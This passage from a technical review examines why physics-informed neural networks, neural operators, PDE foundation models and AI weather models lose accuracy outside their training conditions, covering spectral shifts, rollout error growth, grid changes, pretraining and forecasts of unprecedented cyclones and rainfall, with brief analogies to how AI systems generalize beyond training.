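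To measure this, Fesser and colleagues divide the amplitudes at each time by their sum, so that the shares add up to 1. They then calculate the Wasserstein–Fourier distance between the spectra at two times:

W = Σ |F₁(k) − F₂(k)|

Here F₁(k) and F₂(k) are the total shares of all frequencies up to k at the first and second times, and the sum runs over all frequencies. Suppose that waves with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 at first, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 later. The cumulative shares are 0.8, 1 and 1 at first, then 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so W = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5. If all the amplitudes halve, the shares don't change and W is zero.

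Four equations are too few to establish a rule. A later version of the paper expanded the set to seven and added 50 variants each of Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation, with different coefficients. It measures the shift by adding up W over all pairs of a training time and a later time, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. Among the variants, those with larger shifts tended to have larger errors. The same pattern held for two more complex equations. The Beltrami flow, a three-dimensional fluid flow whose spectrum does not shift, had errors of about 1 percent. For the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, whose spectrum does shift, the largest relative errors were 94 percent in the real part of the solution and 427 percent in the imaginary part.

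This is good evidence of an association, but it does not establish the cause. Lowering the viscosity in Burgers' equation produces both a larger shift and a sharper front, so the 50 variants do not separate the two effects. A solution that shifts only among low frequencies would be a cleaner test. Faster fading also increased the error, although it leaves the shares unchanged. Part of that increase may come from using relative error, which divides by a solution that is approaching zero.

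A constant spectrum also does not guarantee good predictions far ahead. The travelling wave sin(x − t) only changes position, so its amplitudes stay the same and W is always zero. But at any fixed x it is a sine wave in time, and Ziyin and colleagues proved that tanh networks cannot extrapolate a sine wave indefinitely.

If Fesser and colleagues are right, a change in a solution's spectrum should hurt extrapolation even when the solution is becoming smoother. For example, if a cooling rod starts with the temperature sin(πx) + sin(3πx), the second wave fades nine times as fast as the first, so the spectrum shifts toward low frequencies. A PINN should extrapolate this rod's temperature less well than that of a rod that starts with sin(πx) alone, at least until the second wave has almost gone. Spectral bias alone would suggest that the growing smoothness makes the task easier.

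The measure is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because calculating it requires the true solution at later times. Fesser and colleagues also trained a small network to predict a PINN's errors from the true solution's spectra. This network accounted for 85 percent of the variation in errors on five Burgers equations outside its training data, but its inputs included the spectra at later times.

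Shifts in the solution's spectrum also limit Fourier features and similar remedies. Duraisamy argues that these remedies work when the designer knows the relevant frequencies in advance, but that if the spectrum keeps changing, the designer cannot know which frequencies a fixed set will need later.

### Training on related equations

Fesser and colleagues found a way to reduce the errors. They trained one network on three Burgers equations with different viscosities, then froze all its layers except the last and trained that layer on a fourth viscosity. When the first stage covered times up to 1, the error on the new equation after time 0.5 was 82 percent lower than for a network trained from scratch. When both stages stopped at time 0.5, it was still 51 percent lower.

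The second result is more informative because the network had seen no solutions after time 0.5. In the first, it had already learned how similar solutions behave after that time, and only the viscosity was new, within a range it had covered. Fesser and colleagues suggest that training on several related equations gives the network a stronger inductive bias toward solutions of that family. The gains were smaller on the Schrödinger equation, at about half and a third. The diffusion–reaction problem and the Beltrami flow, which have no spectral shift, showed no improvement.

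The method made predictions worse inside the training window. For Burgers' equation, the average loss there rose from 0.002 to 0.033 when the first stage covered all times, and to 0.083 when it stopped at 0.5. The second average is uncertain, because its standard deviation across runs was twice the average.

Another proposed remedy, dynamic pulling, adjusts each training step so that the residual keeps falling. Fesser and colleagues trained 77 networks with it and 60 without it. On average, dynamic pulling considerably increased the errors at later times, yet some of the 77 had smaller errors than any of the 60. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seeds, so this variation is another case of underspecification.

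### Failures inside the training window

Some PINNs are badly wrong even at times that their training covers. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, studied several simple examples, including the convection equation

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The solution of the convection equation carries the starting pattern along at speed β without changing its shape, so a pattern that starts as sin(x) becomes sin(x − βt). The residual points covered the whole period of interest, so the tests did not involve extrapolation. The network's relative error still approached 100 percent when β was above 10.

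The networks were large enough to represent the solution. Training the same network on a slow wave first and then raising β in stages reduced the error at β = 30 from 90 percent to 2 percent. A second method divided the time range into short segments and used the prediction at the end of each segment as the initial condition for the next. On a problem that combined diffusion with a chemical reaction, this reduced the error from 94 percent to about 2 percent with the same total number of residual points.

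The difficulty was therefore in the optimization. As β increases, the residual term makes the loss landscape more rugged, and training gets stuck at a poor solution. Reducing that term's coefficient makes the landscape smoother, but then the network's output no longer satisfies the equation.

More than one group has observed this kind of failure. *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) reports errors of 57 percent for standard PINNs on convection at β = 30 and 98 percent on a reaction equation. A network designed to cover a whole family of coefficients reduced these errors to 9 and 2 percent.

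Spectral bias probably contributes to failures like this. At a fixed position, sin(x − 30t) completes almost five cycles per unit of time, and a network learns such a wave slowly. Methods that target the bias can help. In *Iterative Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-enhanced Features*, Wu, Aguiar and colleagues (2025) alternate between learning a set of features, augmented with random high-frequency waves, and finding the best combination of them. They report more accurate solutions to standard high-frequency problems. But this improvement does not by itself make a network accurate at later times, as the Burgers networks with Fourier features showed.

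### A law that applies only where training checks it

A PINN's loss penalizes violations of the governing equation only at the residual points, and in the Burgers experiment all of these points were at or before time 0.5.

The cooling rod shows how much freedom this leaves. Let u be the true temperature, starting from sin(πx), and consider a function û that equals u up to time 0.5 and afterwards is

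û(x, t) = u(x, t) + c (t − 0.5)³ sin(πx)

For any value of c, this function has the right starting temperature, keeps both ends at zero and satisfies the heat equation exactly up to time 0.5, so its training loss is zero. With c = 8, the middle of the rod is too hot by 1 at time 1, an error as large as its starting temperature. A tanh network cannot switch formulas at time 0.5 as û does, but it can approximate û so closely that its loss is no larger than the small loss that remains after training. Adding residual points before time 0.5 would not rule out any value of c, but a single point inside the rod at a later time would rule out every value except zero.

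A conventional solver applies the equation at every step, whereas in a PINN the equation affects only how training adjusts the weights. Evaluating the finished network at time 0.9 does not involve the equation. In the Burgers experiment by Fesser and colleagues, the average residual was 0.008 inside the training window and 1.2 after it, which suggests that the residual could serve as a warning signal.

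Even within the window, residual points constrain the solution only at separate places and times. *CI-PINN* (2026) shows that the timing of a violation matters as well as its average size, because an early error affects everything that follows. On the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard PINN's residual peaked sharply near the start, and its error then rose quickly. Some equations amplify such errors. In the version of Allen–Cahn that Fesser and colleagues used, small differences near u = 0 grow roughly as e^(5t), so an error of 0.001 at the start could reach about 0.15 by time 1. The method proposed in *CI-PINN* integrates the equation forward from the initial condition, which reduced both the early residual and the later error.

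For an AI system that acts, the closest equivalent to the residual is a rule or reward that training applies to its behaviour in a sample of situations. The PINN results suggest, by analogy, that even a correct rule may fail to govern behaviour in situations where training never applied it. The rod example proves only that wrong continuations exist. Whether a network learns one depends on inductive bias, which led to nearly the right continuation for the diffusion problems but not for Burgers' equation.

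### Newer methods for later times

The simplest remedy is to place residual points at later times, which requires no new data because the equation is known. But those times then become part of the training window, and training a new network for every extension takes a lot of computation. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (*Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, 2025) tested a version that needs less. They trained PINNs on times 0 to 0.5, then sampled the residual between 0.5 and 0.8 and selected the 80 points where it was largest. They retrained only the last layer on these points and measured the error between 0.8 and 1. They also tried more flexible activation functions in the last layer.

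The table gives the average relative errors over ten runs. The third equation, Korteweg–de Vries, describes waves in shallow water.

| Equation | Standard PINN | Later residual points only | New activation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Burgers | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The two changes together reduced the error by 40 percent on average. The later residual points alone reduced it by 11 to 15 percent, and the new activation functions alone by 20 to 33 percent. The improvement from activation functions qualifies the finding by Fesser and colleagues that model choices make no difference, since they had compared only tanh and sine units. The best function also varied between equations. The function x + sin²(x), or Snake with a = 1, helped on Korteweg–de Vries but made the standard PINN worse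 on Allen–Cahn.

These gains may be somewhat larger than a user would see in practice. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues decided when to stop the first stage of training by using the true solution between times 0.5 and 0.8, which a user without a solver would not have. Their results agree with the earlier finding that errors grow with distance from the training window, but the researchers did not test whether spectral shifts are the cause.

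A PINN can fail to extrapolate even on diffusion, which is a favourable case. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) describes a PINN trained on a diffusion problem at dimensionless times from 0.001 to 0.009. The researchers traced an extrapolation failure to a specific feature of the network's architecture and fixed it by changing that feature rather than simply enlarging the model. They tested the modified PINN at times from 0.00075 to 0.012. At times before the training window, its accuracy declined gradually with distance from the window.

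Other methods avoid using time as an input. In *One-Step Evolution for Long-Time Extrapolation* (2026), a network learns to correct one short step of a conventional numerical method, and a program repeats the corrected step to reach later times. The method applies to laws that do not change with time, so a step at time 0.9 follows the same rule as a step at time 0.1. The paper compares it with ten other methods on five equations, after training over a short time window without the true solutions.

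With this approach, later times are no longer unfamiliar in themselves, but the system may still reach unfamiliar states. If a front becomes steeper than any in the training window, the network still has to extrapolate. Spectral bias may also matter more for step-by-step predictors than for ordinary PINNs. Duraisamy points out that each step tends to get the finest detail wrong, and these errors build up over a rollout.

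## Do neural operators stay accurate when the problem changes?

A neural operator that is accurate on familiar problems can become much less accurate when the coefficients, the boundary conditions, the grid or the length of the forecast change. The most damaging change depends on the equation and the architecture. Shikhman showed this by training 750 models (50 random seeds for each combination of three architectures and five equations) and testing each one under several shifts without retraining.

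The three architectures were the FNO, a DeepONet-style model, and the convolutional neural operator (CNO). The CNO calculates each output value from nearby input values at several scales and is designed to keep results consistent when the grid changes. Among the equations, Poisson's describes steady states, such as the final temperature of a plate with a constant heat source. Navier–Stokes describes fluid flow, and Black–Scholes describes the price of a financial option before it expires. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation describes waves that interact with themselves, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes chaotic patterns such as those in flame fronts.

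For each equation, the table gives the average degradation factor for the shift that did the most damage overall. The degradation factor is the worst error under the shift divided by the baseline error, which is the error on the ordinary test.

| Equation | Shift | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Different grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | Stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
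| Navier–Stokes | Longer rollout | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Black–Scholes | New type of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Longer rollout | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The FNO had the lowest baseline error on all five equations. On Poisson's equation it was also the least robust, and its error rose elevenfold even when Shikhman disturbed the input only slightly. The CNO had the highest baseline error there, but none of the four shifts raised it by more than 9 percent on average. Shikhman's explanation is that solutions of Poisson's equation are smooth and mostly low-frequency, which suits an FNO, while the shifts test whether a model gets local detail right. This is an interpretation, because the experiments do not isolate the cause.

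The CNO was far from robust on other problems. On Black–Scholes, its error rose twelvefold when the payoff function, which sets the option's value at expiry, came from a family it had not seen in training. On Navier–Stokes, changing the viscosity raised no model's error by more than 6 percent, but longer rollouts roughly tripled the error of all three models.

Networks that differed only in their random seeds also behaved very differently. For new payoffs, the CNO's factor of 12.2 has a standard deviation of 7.8, and DeepONet's factor of 2.3 has a standard deviation of 2.0. The training data left much of the behaviour under the shift undetermined, as it did for the networks that D'Amour and colleagues retrained.

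### Does the ratio penalize accurate models?

Suppose a shift adds the same error, δ, to every model. The degradation factor is then 1 + δ/E_base, where E_base is the baseline error, so the most accurate model has the largest factor. If δ is 0.02, the factor is 21 for a model with a baseline error of 0.001 and 1.1 for one with a baseline error of 0.2. The first model is still about ten times as accurate under the shift, with an error of 0.021 compared with 0.22 for the second.

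For Poisson's equation on a different grid, the FNO's error grew by a factor of 18.4 and the CNO's by a factor of 1.05. These ratios alone do not show which model was more accurate on the new grid, because the FNO would still have had the lower error if its baseline error was at least 17.5 times smaller than the CNO's.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report both the error and the degradation factor in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* They trained networks on eight equations, using three mixtures of simple and complex examples with the same total amount of data. The average error in every group of test conditions was lower with the most complex mixture than with the simplest. For example, when the time between frames was outside the training range, the error fell from 0.436 to 0.424. But the average degradation factor in those conditions rose from 4.33 to 4.98, because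 the error in familiar conditions fell by a larger proportion, from 0.240 to 0.224. Judged by this ratio, the networks trained on the more complex mixture were less robust, even though they were more accurate on average both inside and outside the training conditions.

The average error in the shifted conditions was 0.436, only 1.8 times the average error in familiar ones. Averaging the individual ratios instead makes the increase look larger, at 4.33 times, because equations with tiny baseline errors produce very large ratios.

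The same networks show a similar pattern as forecasts get longer. Among five architectures, DPOT had the smallest average error on the first predicted frame (0.019) and Poseidon had the largest (0.072). Over ten frames, DPOT's error grew by an average factor of 4.3 and Poseidon's by 2.1. Multiplying these averages gives ten-frame errors of very roughly 0.08 for DPOT and 0.15 for Poseidon, which suggests that DPOT remained more accurate. Across 160 pairs of model and equation, the rank correlation between first-frame error and ten-frame error was 0.86, while first-frame error was almost unrelated to the growth factor (0.04). Some of the 0.86 must arise because certain equations are harder than others at every stage.

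The degradation factor is therefore useful for judging how far to trust a model's reported accuracy in new conditions, but is a poor way to choose between models. The same applies to tests of AI systems that report only how many times more often an unwanted behaviour occurs in a new setting.

A model can also do well on both measures. *PDE-JEPA* (2026) reports results for a surrogate that first learns a compressed representation of how a system evolves. Outside the training conditions, its error on a two-dimensional wave equation rose from 0.114 to 0.157, while five other methods had errors between 0.61 and 1.51. On another benchmark, its error rose only from 0.0074 to 0.0084.

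### How errors grow over a rollout

Longer rollouts were a problem for every architecture on Navier–Stokes, and a short derivation in Shikhman's paper explains why a small error in one step offers little protection. Let ε be the largest error that the surrogate makes in a single step. Let L be the largest factor by which one learned step can stretch the difference between two states. If the prediction is off by eⱼ after j steps, the next step multiplies that error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε:

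eⱼ₊₁ ≤ L eⱼ + ε

The forecast starts from the correct state, so e₀ = 0. It follows that e₁ ≤ ε, e₂ ≤ ε(1 + L) and e₃ ≤ ε(1 + L + L²). After m steps,

eₘ ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(m−1))

If L is not 1, the sum in brackets equals (L^m − 1)/(L − 1). For a one-step error of 0.001 and a rollout of 50 steps, the limits are:

| L | Largest possible error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.05 | 0.21 |
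| 1.1 | 1.16 |

If the states have a typical size of 1, an error of 1.16 is larger than the quantity being predicted. Halving the one-step error would lower the limit to 0.58, while reducing L from 1.1 to 1.05 instead would lower it to 0.21. Over long rollouts, a surrogate's sensitivity to its own errors can matter more than its accuracy at each step.

These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel. The derivation also assumes that ε holds for every state the rollout reaches, including states the surrogate has already distorted. A one-step test on states from the training distribution measures ε only for that distribution, so if a rollout drifts outside it, the error can exceed the calculated limit.

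A surrogate can have low sensitivity and still be inaccurate. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, so an accurate surrogate has to amplify them too. A surrogate that always predicts something close to the average would have a small L and a steady, large error. Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Local Accuracy* that a mediocre model can look stable for this reason. This could explain why DeepONet's average error on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation was slightly lower over long rollouts than in the baseline test.

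Training can reduce error growth directly. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, Farazpay and Bora (2026) trained FNOs on several consecutive steps instead of one, so that the networks learned from inputs containing their own errors. At three levels of viscosity, this reduced rollout error by 30 to 41 percent without giving the networks any information about the equation.

### Frequencies absent from training

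The cut-off in an FNO's Fourier layers can be low. On Black–Scholes, Shikhman's FNO kept 16 frequencies, although a grid of 256 points can represent waves with up to 128 cycles. Some finer detail bypasses the Fourier step, and the nonlinear function in each layer creates new frequencies. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency, since sin²(kx) = (1 − cos 2kx)/2. The network can therefore produce frequencies above the cut-off, but it has no separate weights to correct them.

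Shikhman also calculates the error caused by a strict cut-off. If a model's output contains no frequencies above N, its average squared error is the error on frequencies up to N plus everything that the true solution contains above N. Training can reduce only the first part. The second part is small for smooth solutions, and if the solution has two well-behaved derivatives, the upper bound on this part falls at least sixteenfold each time N doubles.

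Raising the cut-off did not help in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* (Xie and Luo, 2026). Xie and Luo trained an FNO and a DeepONet to predict the shape of a wave like that on a vibrating string at a fixed later time, given its starting shape and the wave speed at each position. The training shapes were sums of low-frequency sine waves, and one test set added higher frequencies.

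| Frequencies kept by the FNO | Error on familiar inputs | Error with higher frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 1.47 |

The FNO's relative error on the higher frequencies was above 1, so it failed in absolute terms. A model that returned zero everywhere would have a relative error of exactly 1.

A simpler version of the problem shows why extra weights do not help. If the wave speed, c, is the same everywhere, a starting shape of sin(kπx) becomes

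cos(kπcT) sin(kπx)

at time T. Each frequency has its own multiplier, cos(kπcT). Someone who knows this formula can calculate the multiplier for any k, but an FNO stores separate weights for each frequency. Learning the right weights for k = 1 to 5 does nothing to set those for k = 20, and training data without such waves leave them poorly determined. The real task is harder because a varying wave speed mixes the frequencies, and Xie and Luo found that the FNO's errors spread over many middle and high frequencies.

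DeepONet had higher errors than the FNO on familiar inputs, but its accuracy fell more gradually as the frequencies rose. Its building-block functions are not tied to a fixed set of frequencies. Xie and Luo used a single random seed, so the size of the difference between the architectures is uncertain.

DeepONet struggles to represent the sudden jumps that occur where two materials meet, because its building-block functions are smooth. *φ-DeepONet* (Roy, Castonguay and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the trunk net an input that identifies the material at each position, which works because the designer knows where the boundary is.

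A neural operator can be more accurate on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When Xie and Luo changed how smoothly the wave speed varied, the FNO's error was 0.06, compared with 0.20 on familiar inputs.

### Running on a different grid

A finer grid samples familiar waves more densely and also introduces new, higher-frequency ones. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these two changes separately. For flow through a porous material, they kept only the lowest frequencies in the data, trained an FNO on a 16 × 16 grid and tested it on grids up to 128 × 128. The network added spurious fine detail, even though the data on the finer grids contained no new frequencies. In a second experiment, they kept the grid fixed and changed the highest frequency in the data between training and testing. The FNO failed again, even when the test data contained fewer frequencies than the training data.

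Much of the spurious detail comes from aliasing. On a grid of 16 points, a cosine with 13 cycles takes the same values as one with 3. A network trained on this grid cannot distinguish them, so what it learns about the slow wave may include effects of the fast one. On a finer grid the two waves have different values, and what the network learned no longer fits either wave.

How much accuracy drops again depends on the equation. When Sakarvadia and colleagues changed both the grid and the frequencies, the loss varied about twofold between grids on Burgers' equation and tenfold on Navier–Stokes. Shikhman's FNO lost only 3 percent of its accuracy on Navier–Stokes when the grid changed. The difference may arise because Sakarvadia and colleagues used turbulent flows, which have a lot of fine detail.

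Solutions of many steady-state and diffusion equations are smooth enough for the guarantee that Subedi and Tewari proved for finer grids. The FNO's eighteenfold increase in error on Poisson's equation is consistent with this guarantee, which allows a small extra error on top of the coarse-grid error. When the coarse-grid error is very small, the extra error can be many times larger.

When Sakarvadia and colleagues added the governing equation to the training loss, their networks did worse than those trained on data alone, perhaps because the combined loss is harder to minimize. Farazpay and Bora identify another difficulty, which arises when the grid is too coarse for the solution. Burgers' equation contains the product of the velocity and its slope, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. For example, if the velocity is 0 at one fine-grid point and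 2 at the next, the average is 1 and its square is 1, but the average of the squares is 2. The correct coarse solution therefore violates the equation in its usual form. On their coarsest grids, penalizing such violations made the error five to six times as large as that of networks with ordinary regularization, although the same penalty reduced the error on finer grids.

The CNO prevents aliasing by restricting the network to frequencies that its training grid can represent, but it then cannot predict any finer detail. Sakarvadia and colleagues had success with training on several grids at once. Most of the examples could come from coarse grids, which take little compute to simulate. Training on two grids improved accuracy mainly on those two, so the approach works by adding the new conditions to the training distribution.

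Training on more hard cases can make a neural operator less accurate on typical ones. *ELADO* (Ehebrecht, Scharle and Atzmueller, 2026) studied a version of Poisson's equation in which ordinary-looking inputs occasionally produce extreme solutions. An FNO's average error was 1.77 times as large on a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard cases as on a typical test set. Training on a similarly balanced set reduced the error on the balanced test by 30 percent but raised it on typical cases by 23 percent. In the hard cases, the true solution tended to be very sensitive to small changes in the input, so their rarity in training was only part of the difficulty.

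### Pretraining on many equations

Developers pretrain a PDE foundation model, a type of neural network, on simulations of many physical systems, then usually fine-tune it on a few examples of a new one. Language models also go through broad pretraining and then fine-tuning, so the results are relevant to whether broader training makes behaviour in new situations more reliable.

Pretraining often helps when examples of the new system are scarce. *RD-JEPA* (2026) compares a pretrained network with an identical one trained from scratch, using three equations for reacting and diffusing chemicals that were not in the pretraining data. The pretrained network was more accurate on all three, and its error was roughly half as large on two of them, the Barkley and lambda–omega equations, whether the networks were given one, five or ten example simulations. In *MeshTok* (2026), pretraining improved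 two architectures on three of four unseen families of equations. The exception was a relative of the Black–Scholes equation from finance, probably because it was least like the physical systems in the pretraining data.

Some models do without fine-tuning. GPhyT, which was trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, infers the dynamics from its input frames. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPhyT made plausible predictions for physical systems absent from its training, though plausibility is a lower standard than accuracy.

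Chu and colleagues found less favourable results when they compared pretrained networks with same-sized networks trained from scratch, using five architectures and eight equations. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations. It reduced Poseidon's error by 38 percent on one system but roughly tripled it on Fisher–KPP, an equation for a spreading population. Fisher–KPP was the easiest equation for most of the networks, with a median error of about 1 percent in familiar conditions, so a large percentage increase there may be small in absolute terms. Larger pretrained networks were usually better, but the smallest one did best in a quarter of the comparisons.

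Farazpay and Bora found that pretraining on related equations can leave a network less accurate even after fine-tuning. They pretrained small networks on other equations and then fine-tuned them on Burgers' equation. With one example of the new equation, the pretrained network had an error of 0.365 and a network trained from scratch had an error of 0.419, a difference within the uncertainty. With 16 examples, the error was 0.186 for the pretrained network and 0.094 for the one trained from scratch. Pretraining on related equations was also worse than pretraining on an arbitrary smooth transformation with no physical meaning, which made little difference. They suggest that pretraining on related equations left the weights in a region where fine-tuning had difficulty finding a good solution. They used only four source families, and the result may not hold for models with much broader pretraining.

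The amount of new data probably explains part of the disagreement. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) tested two foundation models, MORPH and Poseidon, on shock waves and fractures, which differ sharply from the fluid flows that dominated their pretraining. Pretraining could help when there were few examples, but the advantage shrank as more were added. MORPH was more accurate on shocks, and Poseidon was slightly more accurate on fractures.

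A model can have a clear advantage over a few steps and still be unreliable over a long forecast. Park and colleagues fine-tuned four foundation models on seven datasets, using between 1 and 1,024 example simulations. For four of the datasets, they tested on flows with higher and lower Reynolds numbers than in training (the Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a flow). Over short rollouts, at least one foundation model beat both an FNO and a DeepONet trained from scratch in 26 of 30 combinations of dataset and training-set size. This comparison somewhat favours the foundation models, because it takes the best of four against the best of two, but their advantage is still substantial.

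On six of the datasets, they also extended the scoring from frames 10–20 to as far as frame 100. They divided each error by how much the true field varies from place to place, so a model that predicted the field's average everywhere would score about 1. Of 144 trained models, including those trained from scratch, 104 scored below 1 over the short period and only 53 over the full one. Twelve had errors above 10 over the full period, while none had errors that large over the short one. The foundation model Walrus had the lowest error over the full period in 16 of 24 combinations, although its error typically grew by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.0 across all models.

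## How do weather and climate models handle conditions absent from their training data?

AI weather models can forecast record-breaking rain and heat well if similar weather occurred elsewhere in their training data. A model did badly when researchers removed a whole class of storms from its training data. AI climate models produced conflicting predictions for seas warmer than any in the historical record.

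These models are neural surrogates for the whole atmosphere. Most of them train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. A typical network takes temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a global grid and predicts the same quantities 6 or 12 hours later. To forecast a week or two ahead, it repeats this step, using its own predictions as input. The training data usually begin in 1979, and about forty years of weather cannot include every physically possible event.

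### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast the strongest cyclones after training only on weaker ones. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. They used FourCastNet, a weather model based on a variant of the Fourier neural operator. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In the ERA5 dataset, pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly correspond to Categories 3 to 5, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5.

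They trained FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of the data:

| Version | Missing from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random quarter of the samples, none with strong cyclones | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a Category 3–5 cyclone, also a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
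| No Western Pacific | Samples with strong cyclones in that basin | Storms there intensify, but less accurately than with Full |
| No North Atlantic | Samples with strong cyclones in that basin | Storms there intensify, but less accurately than with Full |

The random version is a control with the same amount of training data as the version without strong cyclones, so the latter's poor forecasts must come from which samples were missing. Sun and colleagues trained five networks for each version, each with different starting weights. They tested every network on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting from 51 slightly different estimates of the atmosphere's state, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

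Hurricane Lee strengthened by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the full and random versions showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong cyclones showed the storm weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, with the pressure never falling below 980 hPa. In a later article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues put the ERA5 value at 960 hPa. A forecaster who relied on this version would have expected a much milder hurricane, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable.

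The other storms showed the same pattern. If a forecast began a day before the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening. If it began a day after, when the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the predicted storm weakened towards values found in that data. This resembles the reversion to a constant in image classifiers, but it affected only the storm's strength. The predicted tracks were about as good as those of the full version, probably because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and these winds are not rare.

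The versions also had similar accuracy on global weather, on tropical weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, so the usual tests would not have revealed the failure. By analogy, an AI system's good behaviour on ordinary tasks may be weak evidence of how it will behave in a kind of situation that its training left out.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law that holds above the lowest layer of a cyclone, the gradient-wind balance:

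g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the storm's centre, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, V is the speed of the wind circling the centre, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not, and the full version was not clearly better than the version trained without strong cyclones. The full version still forecast strong storms without satisfying the equation, so a missing law is a poor explanation for the other version's failure, and enforcing the law might not have prevented it.

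### Similar storms in other places

The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these were at middle latitudes and did not help because they work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising moist air, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Storms at middle latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In the tropics, lower pressure goes with much stronger wind, while a deep low at middle latitudes often has weak winds. The network takes all the variables together as input, so a combination of pressure and wind can be unfamiliar even when the training data included similar pressures.

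Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The network trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones correctly forecast that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the network trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain location, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The remaining loss of accuracy may come from having fewer examples, since about half of the strong cyclones in the data were in the Western Pacific.

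*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how two models, GraphCast and FuXi, forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The table gives the highest 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a 100 by 100 kilometre box around the city.

| Source | Peak rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|
| Highest value in the area, 1979–2021 | 33 |
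| ERA5 for the 2024 storm | 60 |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 |

Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast's apparent success at extrapolating to translocation, their term for learning from equally strong storms with similar dynamics in other regions. The wind and humidity around Dubai were each high but not unprecedented. Their combination, which carried a lot of moisture northward, was far outside the local training data. But the training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much moisture and rain.

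As further evidence, they calculated how much a small change in each input, anywhere in the world, would change GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours later. Nearby conditions mattered most, but the forecast also responded to inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They suggest that this wide reach let the network learn about Dubai from distant storms. A simpler possible explanation is that GraphCast, as a graph network, applies the same learned functions at every location, so whatever it learns from a storm over Florida also affects its forecasts for Dubai.

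Retraining GraphCast without those other storms would have tested translocation directly, but it was too expensive. The evidence for it is therefore stronger for cyclones, where the researchers did remove the examples from the training data, than for Dubai.

GraphCast was much less accurate on the heaviest rain worldwide. For the five wettest storms of the same type between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm. The training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm, so these events were rare but not outside the training distribution. A shortage of examples may be one cause of the low forecasts. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai suggest that lead time also matters, because FuXi forecast 44 mm a day ahead but only 25 mm five days ahead, although the event was equally rare in both cases.

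Sun and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to spectral bias, since FuXi's forecasts lose fine detail further ahead. But they also count as spectral bias an effect of the training loss that would smooth forecasts even if the network had no difficulty learning high frequencies.

### Why squared error produces averages

Suppose that, given everything known today, there is a 70 percent chance that tomorrow's temperature will be 30°C and a 30 percent chance that it will be 40°C. If a model forecasts c, its expected squared error is

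0.7(c − 30)² + 0.3(c − 40)²

This is smallest when c is the mean, 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 33.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 30 | 3.0 |
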